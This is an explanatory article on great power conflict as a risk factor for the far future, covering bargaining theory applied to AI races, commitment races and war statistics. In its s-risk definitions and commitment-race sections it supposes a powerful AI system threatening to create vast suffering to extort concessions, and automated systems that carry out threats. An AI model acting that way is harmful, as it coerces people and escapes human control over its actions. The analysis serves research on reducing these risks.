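# Great power conflict, the long-term future and the risk of large-scale suffering

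## What great power conflict is and why it might matter for the far future

Great power conflict is hostile rivalry between the world's most powerful states, ranging from arms races, sanctions and threats to open war. "Great power war" refers only to open war. Most writing on the subject is about the damage such a war would do within a few decades. A smaller body of work, most of it from the years since 2018, is about the far future and whether great power rivalry could end humanity, permanently limit what humanity can become, or cause suffering on an unprecedented scale.

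The interest in the far future comes from longtermism, the view that the effects of present choices on future generations should carry great moral weight. If humanity survives, future people may vastly outnumber those now alive, so an event that prevents or ruins their lives could matter a great deal even if it is unlikely. *Great power conflict*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that this century may well bring technologies that can destroy or reshape whole societies, and that a major war would affect who controls them and under what rules.

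### The basic terms

Scholars have no agreed list of great powers. Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report*, a study for philanthropic donors, defines them as states with global interests and the military strength to defend them against rivals. It names the United States and China, and potentially India and Russia. Brian Tse's 2018 talk *Risks from Great Power Conflicts* instead counts the five permanent members of the UN Security Council: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. A war between China and India would count as a great power war only if India is on the list, and a longer list makes the next great power war look more likely.

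In nuclear strategy, deterrence means preventing an action by threatening harm that outweighs the gain. For example, a government that would like to seize a neighbour's territory holds back because the neighbour's ally might answer with nuclear weapons. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Missile submarines hidden at sea provide it, since they could still fire after an attacker had destroyed every silo and airfield on land. Deterrence is fragile without this capability, because a rival might hope to escape retaliation by striking first.

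Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, intended or not. 80,000 Hours gives an example from 27 October 1962, near the peak of the Cuban Missile Crisis. An American U-2 reconnaissance plane on a routine Arctic mission strayed into Soviet airspace because the northern lights hid the stars and the pilot made a navigation error. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear weapons took off to protect it. The pilot corrected his course before the fighters met. Neither government had intended to escalate, but each response was reasonable given the one before.

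The remaining terms describe AI that might be developed later. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A system that could do most of the jobs people do now would qualify, because a country that had it could expand its economy, and then its armed forces, faster than any state has before. Superintelligence is AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including weapons design and military planning.

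An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. Examples would be a pandemic that killed everyone, or a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, even if it killed few people. An s-risk, short for "suffering risk", is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. For example, a powerful AI system could threaten to create vast amounts of suffering to extort concessions from an opponent, and then carry out the threat. Or a civilisation could settle a great many planets and reproduce on each of them the misery now found on Earth. S-risks and existential catastrophes overlap only in part, because that civilisation would have survived and, by some measures, even flourished.

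### Conflict as a risk factor

Tse treated great power conflict as a risk factor, meaning something that makes other catastrophes more likely or worse, whether or not it is a catastrophe itself. He applied the same reasoning that is used for tobacco, which raises the chance of lung cancer, heart disease and several other illnesses. A health ministry that studied each disease separately could miss how much of the total harm tobacco causes. In Tse's account, great power conflict could lead to extinction directly, for instance through a nuclear war followed by mass starvation, or indirectly, for instance through the careless development of advanced AI.

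The central claim is that rivalry between great powers raises several large risks at once, and can do so without a war. Most of the examples come from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, but according to 80,000 Hours, the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986. Soviet leaders signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but kept developing biological weapons for decades to gain a military advantage. Accidental releases from their research facilities killed dozens of people. False alarms also became more dangerous, because officials under strain were more likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

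Rivalry also damages cooperation on problems unrelated to weapons. In 2022 China withdrew from climate talks with the United States in protest at American diplomacy over Taiwan. Founders Pledge lists five ways tension could lead to catastrophe. Two of them, a failure to cooperate against some other global threat and a technological disaster, could happen without any fighting. The others are nuclear war, a totalitarian regime that becomes permanent, and a war that leaves humanity too weak to survive the next disaster.

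The proposed mechanism for AI is a feedback loop. Leaders come to believe that the country with the best AI will gain a large economic and military advantage, so each side has a reason to hurry and spend less time on safety. This alarms the other side and makes an agreement on safety harder to reach. Tse pointed to India, which developed a nuclear weapons programme after its 1962 war with China, as an older case of war speeding up a dangerous technology.

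The comparison with tobacco has two limits. First, epidemiologists could compare millions of smokers with millions of non-smokers, but there was only one Cold War, and nobody can compare it with a version of the same decades in which the superpowers got along. The examples show that rivalry and dangerous weapons programmes went together, and in the Soviet biological case the motive is fairly clear, but they cannot show how much danger would have remained in a friendlier world. Second, less rivalry does not lower every risk and might raise some, while smokers who quit face no comparable trade-off. Asked about a shared global identity, Tse warned that a system of global governance might increase the chance of permanent worldwide totalitarianism, since no rival would remain outside it.

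### Likelihood, lasting damage and suffering

Arguments about great power conflict often run together three questions that can have quite different answers.

One question is how likely a great power war is, but a high probability does not by itself settle anything about the far future. The 80,000 Hours profile puts the chance of such a war before 2050 at about one in three, but its rough guess is that war has only a 0.05% to 2% chance of directly causing an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. On those figures, most such wars would not destroy humanity's long-term prospects.

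Another is how much lasting damage a war would do. The Second World War killed about 66 million people, but the world's population and economy kept growing afterwards. Its more lasting effects were a changed balance of power and new institutions such as the United Nations. A war can therefore change the long-term future without coming close to causing extinction, though it is much harder to say whether the change is for better or worse. The likelihood of war and the damage it would do may also move in opposite directions. Nuclear weapons may have made leaders more reluctant to start a war but made any war they do start far deadlier, in which case the effect on total risk is unclear.

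Whether a war would increase suffering is a separate question from whether it would end lives. Founders Pledge treats the two together when it describes an existential catastrophe as both causing unprecedented suffering for people now alive and preventing later generations from living happy lives. Extinction would involve terrible suffering for a time, then no human experience at all, good or bad. A war that killed far fewer people but left the victor free to mistreat enormous numbers of beings for centuries could cause much more suffering in total. People who agree on all the facts about these outcomes could still rank them differently, depending on whether they care more about preserving humanity's future or about preventing its worst forms.

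### Where the idea came from

War is one of the oldest subjects of scholarship, but the idea that great power conflict is a risk factor for the far future is recent. Tse gave his talk at a 2018 conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. He suggested that the subject might be "Cause X", the movement's name for a serious moral problem it had so far neglected. He mainly recommended more research, and said he was least certain whether anyone could do much to reduce the danger.

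The philosopher Toby Ord brought the idea to more readers in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk that uses great power war as a leading example of a risk factor. At about the same time, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on s-risks, set out an agenda on conflict involving powerful AI systems. The group worried mainly that an AI system, or people with AI's help, might threaten to cause suffering in order to get their way. Between 2021 and 2023, Stephen Clare added much of the detail, including probability estimates and a causal model of how tension could lead to catastrophe.

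80,000 Hours acknowledges that thousands of people in governments, universities and think tanks work on preventing war, and counts this as a reason against newcomers joining them. It sees a much greater shortage of people who understand both international politics and the risks of advanced AI. Tse made a similar complaint in 2018, saying that most scholars of international relations were paying no attention to emerging technologies.

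### The setting at the end of 2026

The main rivals in AI are the United States and China, and the American government restricts China's access to advanced AI chips. The United States and Russia have the largest nuclear arsenals, with more than 5,000 warheads each, followed by China with more than 600, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. No treaty now limits the size of any of the three arsenals. New START, the last that did, expired on 5 February 2026. It applied only to the United States and Russia, limiting each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 delivery vehicles and providing for inspections, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. The remaining measures are meant to prevent accidents and misunderstandings. For example, the United States and Russia still notify each other before certain missile launches, but China has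 barely any such agreements with the United States, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*.

A three-way deadlock is blocking a new treaty. Russia offered to keep New START's numerical limits for a time, but the American government did not want to restrict its own arsenal while China's was growing, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Садитесь, тройка!*). The American government will accept new limits only if China joins, and China has long replied that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast recorded just after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, a period that would have run out in August.

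On 19 November 2026 the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen, China, and issued a joint declaration. It repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. It contained no timetable and, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out, no steps towards limits. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds for saying that formal talks would begin, though he allowed that the summit might bring them closer, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). More encouragingly, Xi Jinping's statement before the meeting left out China's usual demand for deep American and Russian nuclear cuts. It would be unwise to read much into the declaration itself, because five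 nuclear powers, including Russia, had endorsed the same sentence about nuclear war in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. On AI, Donald Trump said only that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails were good, as The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### Why the evidence is indirect

There has never been a war between great powers armed with transformative AI, or even a full-scale war between two states with large nuclear arsenals. Researchers therefore have to reason from imperfect analogies.

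Bargaining theory explains why states sometimes fight when a settlement would leave both better off, but its conclusions depend on how closely real leaders resemble those in its models. War statistics record what states actually did, but of the 95 wars since 1816 in the data set that 80,000 Hours uses, very few were large, and the earliest were fought with cannons and horses. Histories of nuclear crises are more relevant to a future great power war, but every crisis on record ended without a nuclear war, so historians have no crisis that led to one for comparison.

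Unlike historical studies, experiments can repeat the same crisis hundreds of times, with language models or human players making the decisions, but the players know, or may suspect, that nothing real is at stake. The stakes are real when researchers observe military AI in current wars, but those wars are smaller and the systems less capable than the ones that worry researchers most. Strategic analysts use technical facts, such as how hard it is to find a submarine, to infer how governments might act in situations that none has yet faced. Models of a war's long-term effects extend furthest into the future and depend most on judgement. Founders Pledge, for example, built its model from subjective estimates for each link in a causal chain, then calibrated the result against the few other estimates that existed.

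## Bargaining theory: why states fight, and what advanced AI would change

Bargaining theory treats war as a negotiation that has broken down. Wars destroy lives and wealth, so two governments that could foresee the result of a war would both do better to agree on that result without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why governments sometimes fail to do this even when their leaders weigh the costs carefully. Advanced AI could make several of the failures he identified more likely, though it could also help governments avoid some of them.

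### Why a settlement should exist

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.7, and each side suffers damage equivalent to 10. On average, A would get 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from war, and B would get 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20. Any peaceful split that gives A between 60 and 80 is therefore better for both than war. If A receives 70, each side is 10 better off than the average it would get from fighting. Fearon calls the span from 60 to 80 the bargaining range. Its width equals the combined damage to both sides, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

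The result needs only fairly mild assumptions. The states must be able to divide the prize, they must understand that there is one true probability of victory even if they don't know it, and their leaders must not enjoy gambling. Leaders who dislike risk would accept even worse terms to avoid a war, which widens the range.

This rules out some familiar explanations. The lack of a world government, which many writers give as the cause of war, explains why states are able to fight, but not why they would choose war when both could have had more without one. The expectation of profit does not explain war either, since A expects a profit of 60 from fighting in the example and would still prefer a deal worth 70.

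### Secrets and bluffs

A settlement is hard to find when the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose B has secretly improved its army and now expects to win with probability 0.6, so it will refuse anything below 50. A doesn't know this and still refuses anything below 60. Their demands add up to 110, but there is only 100 to divide.

B could tell A that its army is strong, but a weak B would say the same to get a better deal, so A has little reason to believe it. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its forces had improved. But the Russians would not have believed Japan's claims of strength, and revealing the plan of attack might have ruined it.

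Governments also hide how much they are willing to suffer. Suppose A thinks there is a 75% chance that war would cost B 35 and a 25% chance that it would cost B only 10. A could demand 80, which B would accept in either case, or the full 100, which B would accept only if war would cost it 35. If B refuses, A expects to get 60 from war. Demanding 100 is therefore worth 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 60 = 90 on average, compared with 80 for the safer demand, so A would demand 100 if it wanted to maximize its average gain, despite the 25% chance of war.

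Warnings often do little to correct such guesses. In July 1914 Russia told Germany that it would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering" from St Petersburg. A government can make its warnings more believable by taking a step that a bluffing state would be less willing to take, such as mobilising troops, but mobilising can itself bring war closer.

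Advanced AI would probably give governments more to hide. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies Fearon's theory to the period before one state develops superintelligence. Delaney notes that satellites can help analysts estimate a rival's data centre capacity, but that it is much harder to tell from afar which algorithms are running there and what the resulting systems can do. Spies inside the rival's leading project could supply some of this information. But neither side would have battle records to go on, much as Russia had little evidence of what Japan's reformed army could do. A state might also be unable to demonstrate a capability without losing it. For example, it might have to reveal the software flaw that a cyberweapon exploits, and the rival could then repair it.

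### Promises that states cannot bind themselves to keep

States may fight even when they have no secrets from each other, because one of them would have a reason to break any deal later. Fearon uses this commitment problem to explain preventive attacks.

Suppose A and B now have a prize of 100 to divide in each of two periods. A's chance of winning a war is 0.7 in the first period but only 0.2 in the second, because B is about to acquire much better weapons. The winner of a war takes the prize in every period that remains, and war still costs each side 10. If A fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. If it waits, it can get at most the whole prize of 100 in the first period. In the second period, B will offer only what A could get by fighting then, which is 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. Waiting is therefore worth at most 110, so A attacks.

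The war is still a waste. B can expect only 50 from it, so both sides would prefer an agreement that gave A 70 and B 30 in each period, for totals of 140 and 60. But once B was stronger, it could demand 90 in the second period, and no court or police force could stop it. A can foresee this even if it is sure that B has no hostile intentions today.

A has more reason to attack if the future is longer or its loss of power is larger. In the table below, A's chance of winning is 0.7 in the first period, then falls once and stays at the lower level.

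| Periods | A's later chance of winning | Value of fighting now | Most that A can get by waiting | A's better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 130 | 140 | Wait |
| 2 | 0.2 | 130 | 110 | Attack |
| 3 | 0.5 | 200 | 190 | Attack |
| 3 | 0.2 | 200 | 130 | Attack |
| 10 | 0.2 | 690 | 270 | Attack |

The speed of the change also matters. If A's chance fell from 0.7 to 0.45 and then to 0.2 over three periods, waiting would be worth 180 instead of 130, because A would still be strong enough in the second period to insist on a decent share. A would still attack, but it would have much less to gain.

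Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found a general rule behind such cases: bargaining breaks down when the shift in power within one period is larger than the total the two sides would save by not fighting. In the three-period case where A's chance of winning falls to 0.2, B could expect 80 from a war in the first period and 150 from a war in the second, a rise of 70. Peace would save the two sides only 20, their combined war costs.

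Powell also studied a version in which war permanently destroys a share *d* of the prize and the states care almost as much about the future as about the present. A declining state then attacks if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, a fall of about 11 percentage points is enough. If war would destroy half of it or more, no fall is large enough, since a probability cannot drop by more than 100 percentage points. A full nuclear war might destroy far more than half of what the states were fighting over, in which case even a rival's breakthrough in AI would not make starting one worthwhile. The motive for preventive attack is stronger where leaders expect the attack to do little damage, as they might with the sabotage of data centres. Such sabotage is the basis of a proposed form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction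 (MAIM).

In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion. His example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but if it had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, its control of oil would have given it great leverage over the American economy. Similarly, a government might fear having to accept the terms of a rival with superintelligence on trade and borders indefinitely, even if it did not expect that rival to attack.

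AI might not shift power this fast. Years might pass before a lead in software turned into weapons and trained forces, and rivals might catch up by then. Delaney thinks that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before any state has superintelligence. Burdette and Demelash (2025) are less worried. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they considered three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also thought that a state was more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. If they are right, the more dangerous time could come after the first state builds AGI, while others are catching up.

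A state could also make itself harder to defeat, so that it had less to fear from a rival's progress. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the race takes. In the two-period example, measures that raised A's later chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.5 would remove A's motive to attack.

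### Surprise attacks and indivisible stakes

A commitment problem can arise without any long-term change in power if attacking first gives a large enough advantage. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose the prize is worth 100, war costs each side 10, and A would win with probability 0.85 if it attacked first and 0.55 if B did. A could expect 75 from attacking first, so it would not accept less than that. B could expect 35 from attacking first, so it would not let A have more than 65. No split of the prize can therefore keep both of them from attacking.

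Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often caused wars by themselves. In 1914 European leaders believed strongly in striking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until that summer. He thinks such advantages more plausibly narrow the range of possible deals and leave less room for mistakes and bluffs. AI could have this effect if it made surprise attacks on computer networks more damaging.

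Fearon's remaining explanation is that states cannot divide some prizes, such as the Spanish throne, over which France and Prussia went to war in 1870. He found this logically possible but not very convincing, since governments can usually add money or concessions on other matters to a deal. Powell argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. A and B could draw lots, with a 70% chance that A gets the whole prize and a 30% chance that B does. On average this is worth 70 to A and 30 to B, which is 10 more than each could expect from war. But the loser could go to war anyway. If A lost the draw, it would have nothing, and fighting would still be worth 60.

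Powell's argument applies to superintelligence even if only one state could ever control it. Governments could in principle agree to share the benefits, but the state in control would have to convince the others that it would keep its promise.

Some concessions are dangerous because they change who would win the next dispute. Powell gives the examples of Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. Building on another of Fearon's models, he explains that states can keep bargaining peacefully as long as each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly. War becomes likely when a single concession shifts it suddenly and sharply, as the loss of a mountain pass might. A deal that required a state to hand over its most advanced chips, or a copy of its best AI model, could cause a similar shift.

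### The security dilemma

Even states that want only to keep what they have may find it hard to stop arming. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) gives the standard explanation, which is that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also raid a rival's coast and cut off its colonies. When Germany began building a powerful fleet before the First World War, Britain saw it as an offensive weapon, while the Germans saw their own trade and colonies as vulnerable to the British fleet.

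Planners sometimes overlook the option of restraint. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

The dilemma is worst when a state would not survive being cheated. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was safe enough on its island to wait until an aggressor had revealed its intentions. Austria had strong neighbours and felt it had to intervene early. American officials later disagreed along similar lines about the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could survive a temporary Soviet lead, while supporters expected catastrophe if the Soviets got the bomb first. Much of the disagreement about racing to build superintelligence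 is likewise about whether a state could survive a rival getting there first. If the first state to build it could disarm all the others, no state could safely wait to see what its rivals would do.

States could escape the security dilemma by showing that they were arming only for defence. Montgomery (2006) argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that they can do this safely only when offensive weapons differ from defensive ones and neither kind has the advantage. AI fits the first condition poorly, because a model that finds flaws in software can help a defender repair them or an attacker exploit them, and the data centre looks the same from outside either way.

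Fearon objects that the security dilemma alone cannot explain why frightened states go from an arms race to war when they could negotiate. The dilemma becomes more dangerous when the new weapons also shift power quickly or give an advantage to the side that strikes first.

### Chicken and commitment races

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. Suppose that if only one driver swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both swerve, neither gains or loses anything, and if they crash, each loses 10. Each driver does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. A driver who visibly threw the steering wheel out of the window would therefore win, since the other could only swerve or crash. If both drivers threw out their wheels at the same moment, they would crash.

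A commitment race is a contest to be the first to make an irreversible threat. Leaders have usually struggled to make such threats believable because their rivals know they can change their minds. With AI, a government might set up a system that carried out a threat automatically, then let its rival inspect the code. Each side would want to commit first, perhaps before it had learned much about the other's position. The two governments could end up with incompatible demands that neither could withdraw.

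Firmer threats could sometimes make war less likely. If A's chance of winning in the two-period example were instead going to fall to 0.3, waiting would be worth at most 120 to A, less than the 130 it can expect from fighting now. But if A could bind itself to fight in the second period unless it received 40, B would have no reason to refuse, since war would also leave B with 60. Waiting would then be worth up to 140, so A would no longer want to attack now. Fearon makes the general point that a declining state that could commit to fight later would not need to fight now. But B could make a commitment too. If B had already bound itself to offer no more than 20, A would gain nothing by making its threat. If both had committed themselves, they would fight.

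Openness has mixed effects on this kind of race. A government that monitors its rival closely may discover an automatic retaliation system while there is still time to object. But a threat works only if the other side knows about it, so being able to prove what a system will do makes such systems more tempting to build, including ones that threaten to cause suffering.

### How AI could make agreements easier

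AI could also remove some of the causes of war. If two governments trusted the same computer simulation, and one side won 70 of every 100 simulated wars, they could divide what they were disputing 70 to 30 and avoid the losses of a real war. A secure system might even let both sides enter their military secrets and see only the estimated odds. With it, Japan could have shown its strength in 1904 without revealing its plans. But each government would have a reason to enter false data, so someone would still have to check the data.

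Inspectors could use AI to search satellite images, electricity records and chip shipments for signs of a secret project. Special hardware might one day let a government prove that a data centre had stayed within an agreed limit without revealing everything the centre had been doing. These tools would make cheating easier to detect, but detection alone does not stop a state that has become strong enough to ignore complaints.

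Credible promises would do the most to avert preventive war. In the original two-period example, the agreement that gives A 70 in each period fails only because B could break it. If B could hand the division of the prize to an AI system that neither side could alter, A would get 140 from peace and only 130 from war. So far this is speculation, and a government with physical control of the system might switch it off. An older solution is for the rising state to give away part of its new strength. This is how Fearon interprets the European practice of "compensation", in which powers adjusted their gains to preserve a balance. A state close to building superintelligence could try something similar by giving its rivals access to the technology.

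Better information does not guarantee peace, however. Powell discusses Britain in the 1930s, which made a series of concessions while unsure how much Hitler wanted. As British leaders learned more, they became convinced that no terms they would accept would satisfy him, so they became more willing to fight. Governments that used AI to learn exactly what their rivals wanted might sometimes reach the same conclusion.

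### What the theory leaves out

Fearon set aside leaders who reason badly, though many other scholars blame wars on them. The historian Geoffrey Blainey, whom Fearon quotes, traced overconfidence before wars to national moods with no basis in fact. Even sensible analysts can disagree about the same evidence on a complicated new weapon. Fearon finds this plausible but does not count it as fully rational, because he assumes that perfectly rational people with the same information would agree on the odds. Since experts already disagree widely about what AI will be able to do, honest mistakes could matter as much as bluffs in a future crisis.

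Fearon also left out leaders who gain from war while others suffer the losses, though he considered them very important in practice. Powell shows how such leaders could start a war their country would be better off avoiding. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of a prize worth 100, and A would win with probability 0.7. War is worth 56 to A as a whole, and B would let A have up to 76 to avoid it, so a deal should be possible. But suppose A's ruling faction takes 80% of the country's share when in office and 20% when out of office, and winning a war would raise its chance of staying in office from 50% to 90%. The faction can expect about 41 from war, but only half of whatever A receives in a settlement. It would therefore need A to receive about 83, which is more than B would concede. Better verification between the two countries would not help, because the faction is worried about losing power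 to its opponents at home.

The historical record gives the theory mixed support. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the early 1950s, when it had a large nuclear lead that it expected to lose. President Eisenhower did consider the possibility in a 1953 letter quoted by Powell, where he worried that the cost of deterring the Soviets indefinitely might drive the country to war or dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, Americans would have to ask whether their duty to future generations required them to start a war at the best available moment. Many wars between great powers may therefore have had a strong preventive motive, even if such motives usually don't lead to war.

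The theory also explains why wars start better than it explains how they end. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) point out that existing accounts of commitment problems do not explain how fighting resolves them. This gap matters for AI because an attack that set back a rival's programme by a few years would leave the attacker facing the same problem once the rival rebuilt.

Predicting particular wars is harder still. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that chance plays a large part in whether a dispute turns violent. He compares explaining a single war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If he is right, bargaining theory can identify conditions that make war more likely, such as a rapid shift in power, but researchers need other evidence to estimate how likely war is.

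## How often great powers fight and how large the wars become: statistics and forecasts

By the usual count, the great powers have fought about two very large wars per century over the last five hundred years. No two of them have fought each other since 1945, or since 1953 if the Korean War counts. Researchers disagree about whether this is a lasting change or luck, which explains much of the difference between their forecasts.

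### The wars on record

Most researchers use Correlates of War, a project whose main list contains 95 wars between states that began between 1823 and 2003, each of which killed at least 1,000 soldiers in battle. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. According to 80,000 Hours, the median war killed 8,000 soldiers, but the mean is 334,000 because a few wars were enormous. The Second World War caused about 16.6 million battle deaths, roughly half the total for all 95 wars. Battle deaths exclude civilians, who made up most of that war's dead.

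The list has a European bias. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, point out that for the 19th and early 20th centuries it includes only wars between powers that Britain or France recognised as states. It therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, when European armies were conquering much of both. This makes the 19th century look more peaceful than it was and could hide a later decline in war. Spagat and his co-authors prefer Project Mars, a newer list of 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011. It includes any war between organised armies that killed at least 500 people on the battlefield, whether or not the armies belonged to states.

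Death counts can be very uncertain. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the Taiping Rebellion in 19th-century China. Historians commonly estimate that it killed about 20 million people, but the Correlates of War dataset includes only about 111,000 battle deaths, all from the later part of the conflict.

Neither list covers wars before 1800, so estimates of how often great powers fight usually rely on the political scientist Jack Levy, who studied wars from 1495 onwards. Levy counted ten "general wars", meaning wars that involved at least two-thirds of the great powers and killed more than 1,000 soldiers per million people. That is two per century, slightly more than the average of 1.5 per century across the seven studies of general wars that he later compared.

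The Uppsala Conflict Data Program publishes a yearly count that includes much smaller conflicts. The newest figures, in Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), cover 2025. There were eight conflicts between states that year, up from two in 2023 and the most since the count begins in 1946. There were 65 conflicts involving at least one state, also a record, and 13 of them killed at least 1,000 people in battle. Russia's war in Ukraine accounted for about 62% of the world's battle deaths. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, lists other clashes between states, including those between India and Pakistan, between Thailand and Cambodia, and among Israel, Iran, Yemen and the United States. None of these conflicts had great powers on both sides, so the long quiet period continues, but they show that states in general have become more willing to fight each other.

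### Whether Korea counts

American and Chinese soldiers fought each other in Korea between 1950 and 1953. China had an enormous army but was poor, had only just emerged from a civil war and had no nuclear weapons. Researchers who consider it a great power at the time date the peace between great powers from 1953, while 80,000 Hours dates it from 1945.

Using the same definition for earlier centuries matters more than the eight-year difference. The rate of two per century is based on general wars, which exclude the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 because it involved only two great powers. A list that includes the Korean War should also include that war and others like it, which would raise the historical rate and make the peace since 1953 more surprising.

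### Why a long quiet period proves little

If the chance of a great power war had always been 2% a year, which matches two wars per century, each year would have a 98% chance of passing without one. The chance of 73 such years in a row would be 0.98^73, or about 23%, so a peace as long as the one since 1953 would be somewhat lucky, but not remarkable.

| Constant chance of war each year | Chance of 73 years of peace (since 1953) | Chance of 81 years of peace (since 1945) |
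|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 75% | 72% |
| 1% | 48% | 44% |
| 2% | 23% | 19% |
| 4% | 5% | 4% |

Researchers conventionally reject an explanation if it gives what happened a chance of less than 5%. If the annual risk of great power war were 2%, the peace would have to last 148 years before they could reject that figure, or until about 2101 if it began in 1953. But the peace so far is still some evidence that the risk is lower, because it is about three times as likely at an annual risk of 0.4% as at 2%. Anyone who took both possibilities seriously in 1953 should now give more weight to 0.4% than they did then.

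This arithmetic assumes that the risk is the same every year, however long the peace has lasted. That may be wrong for particular pairs of states. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* (Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues, 2023) measured the gaps between successive conflicts of the same two states from 1816 to 2014. Short gaps were common and a few were extremely long, a pattern in which the yearly chance of renewed conflict falls as the peace continues. The seven decades since American and Chinese troops last fought might therefore be more reassuring than they would be if the risk were constant. However, the pattern could also arise simply because some pairs are much more hostile than others. The most hostile pairs would soon fight again, so the pairs with long gaps would mainly be the friendlier ones.

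### Why a few wars are so much larger than the rest

The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson discovered in the mid-20th century that the sizes of wars roughly follow a power law, in which the probability of a war with *x* deaths is proportional to *x* raised to the power −*α*. The exponent *α* determines how quickly wars become rarer as they get larger. If *α* is small, the distribution has a heavy tail, so a few extreme wars account for most of the deaths.

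In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) used modern methods to test Richardson's idea on the Correlates of War list. The 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths fit a power law well, with an exponent *α* of 1.53 ± 0.07. The chance that a war exceeds a given size is proportional to that size raised to the power −(*α* − 1), so a war that has passed some size above the threshold has about a 30% chance (10^−0.53) of ending up more than ten times larger than that size. For example, a war that has killed 100,000 soldiers has about a 30% chance of killing more than a million and about a 9% chance of killing more than ten million. Given the uncertainty in the exponent, the 30% figure could be anywhere from about 25% to 35%.

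Few everyday quantities are distributed this way. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines a United States in which people's heights follow a power law but the average height is unchanged. About 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring people one at a time could measure a great many before reaching a giant, and might wrongly conclude that giants no longer existed.

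An ideal power law with an exponent below 2 has an infinite average. In practice, the average size of past wars never stabilizes, because the next huge war can change it greatly. Death tolls from a few quiet decades are therefore a poor guide to how large future wars will be.

The 30% figure averages over very different wars. Most states could not kill a million soldiers, while the United States and China clearly could, so a war between them might be more likely to grow. But fear of nuclear weapons might lead them to stop earlier than past combatants did. There have been too few modern great-power wars to fit a separate curve to them.

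### Whether the long peace is a real change

The historian John Lewis Gaddis introduced the phrase "long peace" in 1986, when the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided all-out war for four decades. He was surprised that they had not fought despite provocations that might have led to war in earlier times. He did not mean that the world had been peaceful, and he mentioned many long and devastating limited wars. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), argued much more broadly that violence of almost every kind had declined.

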